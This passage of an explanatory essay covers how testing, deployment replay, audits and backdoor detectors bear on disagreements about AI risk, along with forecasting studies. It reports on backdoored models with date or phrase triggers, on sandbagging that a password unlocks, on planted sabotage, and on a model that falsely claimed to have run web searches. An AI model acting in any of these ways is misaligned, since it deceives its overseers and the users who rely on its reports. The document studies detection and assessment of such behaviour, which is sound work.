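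Salako and Zhao list several reasons why failures cluster. An autonomous vehicle may make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. They model this with the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. An assessor who doubts independence can end up less confident after a perfect record than after a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that a system with rare but long bursts of failure also produces long clean records, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. Salako and Zhao warn that testing is sometimes futile unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand, because enough passes would eventually lower that confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*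 (2022) recommends replacing the independence assumption with a broader model and then drawing the most cautious conclusion it allows.

### When the inputs or the system change

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. Engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. If a fault affects only legal documents, which make up 1 in 10,000 tests, the system will fail 1 test in 10,000. If law firms then adopt it and legal documents become 1 request in 100, the same system will fail a hundred times as often.

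Even rewording a request can matter this much for a language model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ways that weren't meant to trick the model they were testing. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, they estimated 19% of tries. Butler and Finelli noted that if a failure rate changes over time, testers need still more tests because they must estimate it separately for each period.

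Developers also replace the system being tested. By December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 had followed Mythos 5, the model in the July incident. Tests of an old version are evidence about a new one only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and the old tests cannot show that they are.

In the earlier case, Ann and Ben consider only "sound" and "faulty", and a faulty system has a failure rate of 1 in 20. The old system has passed 135 tests, so Ben's probability that it is faulty has fallen from 0.91 to 0.01. The developer then releases a new version. Ben thinks the new version may be like the old one, meaning that both are sound or both are faulty. If so, his probability that the new version is faulty is 0.01. If not, the old record is irrelevant and his probability is 0.91. His overall probability is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely he thinks each case is.

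| Ben's probability that the new version is like the old one | His probability that it is faulty | Further passes he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 72 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 135 |

A longer record for the old system would hardly help. If it had passed a million tests and Ben's probability of likeness were 0.70, he would still need 71 further passes. The new version also reopens the disagreement. If Ann's probability of likeness is 0.95, she gives "faulty" a probability of 0.01 for the new version and Ben gives it 0.28, although both gave it 0.01 or less for the old system.

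Ann and Ben could look at the developer's history to settle how alike successive versions are. For a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini use Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will succeed again. If six earlier updates had all preserved soundness, Ann and Ben could both use 7/8 as the probability that the next one will too. But they would have to know that those systems were sound, and that the next update is the same kind of change as the others. Littlewood and Strigini add that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists.

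Salako and Zhao describe methods for cases where an assessor has evidence that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Rerunning the old tests on a retrained AI model would show this only for the inputs in those tests. If faulty systems fail only 1 test in 10,000, Ben needs about 37,000 further passes instead of 72, and a similar number after every update.

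## Evidence that could tell the remaining hypotheses apart

Passed tests don't distinguish "sound" from "conditional" systems, so Ann and Ben need evidence that the two kinds of system would produce with different probabilities. Developers already collect some such evidence. Anthropic's (2025) sabotage risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model draws on an alignment audit, trials with deliberately flawed models and the model's behavior after release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, listed the same kinds of evidence in its review of the report.

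Suppose Ann and Ben have seen enough passed tests to dismiss the faulty hypothesis, leaving Ann with a probability of 0.90 for "sound" and Ben with 0.10.

### Replaying real conversations

Ben expects trouble in ordinary use, so he learns more from tests that closely resemble it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations between people and an OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. With this method, testers don't have to guess what people will ask, and the prompts contain few cues that the model is being tested.

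The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the post-release rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

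Replay hid the test well. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, replays scored within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Programming work is harder to replay because the model acts on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tool responses, and a detector that compared real sessions with imitated ones did no better than chance. The system under test might still notice something that this detector missed.

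Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a conditional system would misbehave in 3 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, which is about the lowest rate at which the researchers expected to notice a new kind of misbehavior. Then 100,000 clean replays favor "sound" by about 20 to 1, and Ben's probability that the system is sound rises from 0.10 to 0.69. If they instead agree that a conditional system would misbehave once in 10 million conversations, even a million clean replays raise his probability only to 0.11.

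So Ann and Ben must already agree on how often a conditional system would misbehave in conversations like the replayed ones. Ben may think the rate is zero. The main study left out business customers and programming sessions, and he worries that the system will make unauthorized transfers from a company's accounts, which replayed chats would not test.

Ann and Ben must also have the same data. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot see the conversations that make this evidence strong. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. If Ann works for the developer and Ben does not, he has to rely on WildChat or on her account of the private data, and the merging theorems no longer apply to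 them.

### The record of use after release

After release, the system handles real users, money and files, so nothing has to be simulated. Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on conversations from after each release. One kind of misbehavior, which they call calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. From replay, they had predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the rate in use was 35.2. The researchers trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers could fix, but replay alone underestimated this rate by a factor of about 21.

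A clean record is weak evidence if reviewers would not recognize a failure. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors carried out 104 audits of 22 records of research work, 12 of which contained sabotage. After 90 minutes, each auditor estimated the probability that the record was sabotaged, but these estimates barely distinguished the sabotaged records from the honest ones. When reviewers clear sabotaged and honest records about equally often, their verdict has a likelihood ratio near 1, even though the misbehavior is in the record.

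Ann and Ben must also agree on the chance, c, that the circumstances in which a conditional system misbehaves have already come up. If people would notice the misbehavior, a sound system is certain to have a clean record and a conditional one has a clean record with probability 1 − c, so a clean record favors "sound" by a factor of 1 / (1 − c). If Ben does not know what the circumstances are but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they have already come up, the factor is 1.67 and his probability that the system is sound rises to 0.16.

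If he knows that they have not arisen, c is zero and the factor is 1. The number of conversations does not appear in the formula, so even a billion of them would not change his odds. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write safe code unless the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and to insert security flaws if it did. A record of use from 2023 would have shown nothing wrong with such a model.

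Testers could have caught it by typing in a later date, but they can't test the system in Arvan's example this way, because it waits for real power. People also tend to give a system more authority because its record is clean, so the record usually comes from lower-stakes situations than the decision it is supposed to support.

### Evidence from inside the system

Santos-Grueiro concluded that telling the remaining hypotheses apart would take information beyond a system's inputs and outputs. If a system switches its behavior in response to a trigger, something in its parameters must produce the switch, and an aligned system has no such mechanism. The two systems could therefore differ internally while giving the same answer to every test.

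Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such a mechanism without knowing the trigger or the behavior. Models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the trigger, so the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, which often makes it reproduce some of its training examples. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this output and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied and differ from the usual ones. The scanner raises an alarm if one of the ten most suspicious phrases changes the model's behavior sharply.

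The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models with the date trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The public model has learned the suspect's ordinary computation but was not trained on the trigger for the hidden behavior, so the difference is large near the trigger. In one example, the suspect quoted the villain Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter, and the difference on such messages was about 200 standard deviations above normal. Prompts related to a trigger often stand out too, so an auditor can find the right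 area without guessing the exact words. But the method relies on the public model being clean, and a flaw that both models shared might not show up.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a third method, which retrains the suspect model on a small fixed set of examples and also requires no knowledge of the trigger. This method too has worked only in controlled settings.

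Now suppose Ann and Ben agree that a detector flags 80 percent of conditional systems and 5 percent of sound ones. A clean result then has probability 0.95 for a sound system and 0.20 for a conditional one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 in favor of "sound". A clean result therefore raises Ann's odds of "sound" from 9 to 42.75 and Ben's from 0.11 to 0.53.

| Detector's result | Likelihood ratio, sound to conditional | Ann: sound | Ben: sound | Gap |
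|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Clean | 4.75 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flag | 1/16 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| Clean on three independent detectors | 107 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

One clean result lowers Ben's confidence that the system is conditional more than any number of passed tests could, though he still thinks it probably is. Three clean results would nearly end the dispute, but only if they came from detectors that miss different systems, not from one detector run three times.

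The strength of a clean result as evidence depends mostly on how many conditional systems the detector misses. If it flagged 20 percent of sound systems instead of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall only from 4.75 to 4. If it missed 80 percent of conditional systems instead of 20 percent, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

### How often training produces conditional behavior

Ben's odds depend on how often ordinary training produces conditional systems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training data contains both good and bad examples. Earlier work had found that a model trained only to write insecure code also starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Mixing in ordinary helpful conversations seems to remove this effect.

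Dubiński and colleagues found that the apparent cure can leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures containing up to 90 percent insecure code, and fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. Then they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, 22 percent of answers were misaligned. In some models, the misalignment persisted after training on a further 10,000 examples of good behavior. They trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. None of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

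In the mixtures with insecure code, nobody taught the model to treat the formatting as a signal, so the result supports Ben better than experiments that deliberately teach a model two rules. But the researchers did put the bad examples in, and Ann can reply that a careful developer's data contain far fewer, or that later training removes more of the effect. The study would shift both of them by the same factor only if they agreed on how closely the developer's training resembles these experiments. Testers can also use the study's result by repeating their tests with cues taken from the training data. Conditional systems of this kind would then start to fail the tests.

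### Audits of models with known flaws

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds by planting a flaw in a model, called a *model organism*, and giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each one and made ten guesses about its behavior. It guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of runs with only a chat interface, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

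The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all tools, it was 51 percent for models that learned the behavior from documents describing it and had lighter training against confessing, and 22 percent for models that learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If an auditor misses 78 percent of hidden behaviors, a clean report favors "sound" by a factor of at most 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3, and Ben's probability rises only from 0.10 to about 0.12.

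Audits by people have had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. Using about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts, the auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated summaries alone exposed only one saboteur. The three saboteurs had not been taught to hide what they were doing.

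In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, the auditors faced a harder opponent. One team trained some models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some honest models odd but harmless habits. After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. At face value, those results would make a flag from this team evidence that a model was honest, but Taylor and colleagues say that they tested too few models to estimate error rates. When the auditors were allowed to retrain the models, training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

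### Checking the detector

To measure the figures of 80 and 5 percent, researchers need some systems they already know to be conditional and others they already know to be sound. They use model organisms as the conditional systems and usually treat ordinary models, in which nobody planted anything, as the sound ones, though these may not be sound. A detector's error rates on systems that became conditional by accident are harder to measure, because identifying those systems would itself require a detector with known error rates. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names validation, or knowing whether an audit caught everything, as one of two main challenges for alignment audits.

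Error rates measured on some planted flaws do not transfer reliably even to other planted flaws. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that triggers planted with more or less training than usual were much harder to detect. In one case, a detector's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages a model's general abilities, and that one common interpretability tool works worse on the more damaged models. Tests on those models would therefore understate how well the tool works on an undamaged one.

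Shared calibration data do reduce disagreement about the detector. Suppose Ann expects it to catch 90 percent of planted flaws and Ben expects 50 percent, each as confident as someone who has seen ten cases. If both then learn that it caught 36 of 41, their estimates become 88 and 80 percent. More trials would bring them closer.

The trials don't show whether the measured rates apply to the system that Ann and Ben disagree about. If that system has a blind spot, like a self-driving car that has never driven in snow, it may have no trigger for a detector to find. Suppose the detector flags conditional systems only as often as sound ones, 5 percent of the time, when the measured rates don't apply. How much a clean result changes each observer's opinion then depends on how likely that observer thinks it is that the rates apply.

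| Chance that the measured rates apply | Ann: sound | Ben: sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Both say 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Ann says 0.9, Ben says 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the clean result leaves Ann and Ben slightly further apart than their starting gap of 0.80. Ann trusts the detector more, so the result moves her odds by a factor of 3.5 and Ben's by 1.7.

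Trying the detector on many kinds of model organism could narrow this difference. If it worked on nine kinds out of ten, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, that it will work on the next kind, which is the value in the middle row. To apply that probability to a system from ordinary training, Ben would have to accept that such a system is just another kind, and trials on planted flaws can't establish that.

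Use after release has revealed a few flaws that nobody planted, such as calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later confirmed that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found that flaw before release. With enough such cases, Ann and Ben could estimate, without relying on model organisms, how often a method catches accidental flaws. But all of these flaws would already have come to light, so Ben could still doubt that the method would catch a system that misbehaves only in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

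## Attempts to settle disputes about AI risk with evidence

People who disagree about AI have tried to name observations that would bring their opinions closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the best documented attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

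### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven "skeptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate prediction, and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

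The median skeptic spent 80 hours participating, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side would have.

The median skeptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to notice AI risk, which they could have learned without joining the project.

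Rosenberg and colleagues found it unsurprising that neither group moved far toward the other, since the groups started with different priors and discussion gave them little new evidence. The merging theorems do not guarantee agreement in that situation. They describe observers who have already thought through every argument and change their minds only in response to data. Real people can learn from an argument they had not considered, but these participants seem to have understood the arguments and found them unconvincing.

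### The best question they found

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, each participant gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

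They then gave each question two scores. Its *value of information* measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Its *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates, averaged over "yes" and "no" and weighted by a compromise between their probabilities for each answer.

The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether METR, the evaluation nonprofit, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant. The pair with the median score on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

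| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

By the institute's measure, learning whether evaluators find the abilities should reduce Yael and Blake's disagreement by 5.35 percent, leaving a gap of about 21.5 points. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap widens, because Yael's estimate rises much more than Blake's. The gap is still expected to narrow overall because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, in which case Yael worries less.

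Blake and Yael would not both expect that narrowing. A coherent observer's probability is a martingale, so Yael should expect, on average, to stay at 22.9 percent and the gap to stay at about 22.7 points. Blake, who thinks the alarming finding less likely, should expect Yael to come down to about 21.1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a skeptic at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later rising above 1 percent.

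The table implies that if evaluators find nothing, Yael's odds of catastrophe fall to 0.81 times their previous value. Yael would need about 24 independent findings of that strength to reach Blake's 0.2 percent, and this question supplies only one, in 2030. Blake and Yael make different predictions but mostly agree about which answer is bad news, so the main obstacle to their agreeing is too little data.

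### Different readings of the same event

On other questions, the participants disagreed about which answer would be bad news. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a probability of 43 percent and the median skeptic 2 percent. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was near. The concerned group was also split, with six expecting to worry less and five to worry more. The institute's measure implied that learning the answer would move the median pair further apart.

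Another question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent. Of the nine skeptics who answered, seven would not change their estimates. Each group said it would learn more if people like its own members changed their minds than if people like the other group's members did.

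These are disagreements about likelihood ratios, and more data would not necessarily remove them. Some may come from how the questions are worded. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people asked about an AI that resists shutdown may picture different events. Someone who expects dangerous systems may imagine one that defies a government, while someone who does not may imagine a trivial case that technically counts. Two people who answer the question differently might still respond the same way to the actual event.

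The stated likelihoods were also unreliable. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered theirs that spring because of political attention to AI. One question asked about AI systems causing two deadly incidents of increasing size. Concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37 percent after ten minutes on the question and 17 percent after an hour.

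Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to wider differences in outlook. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out. In the theorems' terms, these are differences between priors, but they need not violate absolute continuity. Because the lowest starting estimate, one in a billion, was above zero, evidence could in principle raise it to one half, though the odds would have to double about 30 times. A person's probability for a single event does not reveal what else that person has ruled out, so the study cannot show whether any two participants had incompatible priors.

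The groups were closer over longer periods. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent probability to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the median skeptic gave 30 percent. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, and the skeptics put most of it later. Part of their dispute is therefore about timing, and that part will slowly be settled as time passes.

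### What the institute has reported since

A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025. The institute also checked 38 short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament against what had happened by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is some reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, which depends on much besides pace.

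Superforecasters in that tournament predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035. Experts predicted 2030, and it happened in 2025. Two other people had staked part of their reputations on the question.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best known writers on AI risk, tried to find events on which their forecasts differed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, with years of visible growth and heavy investment before the most dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden jump.

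Yudkowsky named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, or a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the first, and did not expect the second until after the main danger had come. They disagreed about whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end looked less than four years away, when the winnings would be of little use to him. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear-cut one that would resolve in time.

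*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and a prediction market on the question later resolved "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

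The likelihood ratio is 16% / 8% = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and one who had favored Christiano by 9 to 1 would still favor him by 4.5 to 1. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit.

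Questions like this settle disputes slowly. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities are right, he wins only 16 percent of such questions and loses a little on the others, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per question. Moving an observer from 9 to 1 odds for Christiano to 9 to 1 odds for Yudkowsky takes 6.3 bits, or nearly 130 independent questions on average. The Olympiad result provided about twenty times as much evidence as observers could have expected from the question in advance.

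People also disagreed about how much the result should count. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight if an AI won. He still endorsed that way of assigning weights in general, but added that it would be reasonable not to update much in this case because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable. Christiano considered the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on whether progress in heavily funded areas is smooth. Yet he said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which would more than double the odds.

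The main obstacle was that the two views gave nearly the same probabilities to most events that anyone would soon observe. They diverge sharply only about the late stages of AI development, much as Ann and Ben nearly agree about the next test but disagree about what happens later. The record does not show whether the two theories really imply such similar forecasts or whether their proponents had not yet worked out what each implies for particular events.

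### Experts in 2026

Since 2025 the institute has run a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most forecasts implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies have suggested in their warnings about imminent superintelligence.

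On some questions, opinions have moved closer together. The panel twice rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. On average, both groups took the AI progress they had seen in that time as evidence of a larger effect. This looks like merging, though two surveys are too few to show a trend.

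The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked in May and June about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on the pace of progress up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

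If two experts accept these figures but disagree about the pace, their estimates for 2100 could be as far apart as 2 and 10 percent. Events by 2030 would then close the gap, because the experts already agree on which estimate follows from each pace.

Different expectations about the pace of AI progress cannot explain every disagreement, however. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The panel's median expert gave a less extreme catastrophe only a 5 percent chance by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Part of the panel's own disagreement was over whether early disasters would trigger protective laws before a catastrophe could grow that large.

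Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. This is consistent with his higher long-term estimate, which mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. An outsider could agree with him about every current model and still think that estimate far too high. More tests of current models would help resolve their disagreement only to the extent that both expected future models to resemble current ones.

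Readers cannot tell from published estimates which condition for merging has failed, because each estimate combines a person's prior with everything they have learned since. If one person gives catastrophe a probability of 10 percent and another gives it 1 percent, their odds differ by a factor of 11. They may have started with the same prior and read the evidence differently, or started with prior odds that differed by a factor of 11 and read the evidence identically. Lab staff may also have seen internal results that outsiders have not, in which case the theorems do not apply.

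People can avoid this problem by stating in advance how they would respond to a result. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain scores on tests. When the scores come in, anyone can compare two forecasters' answers to see whether they disagree about how much the scores should change the estimate or only about the initial estimate.
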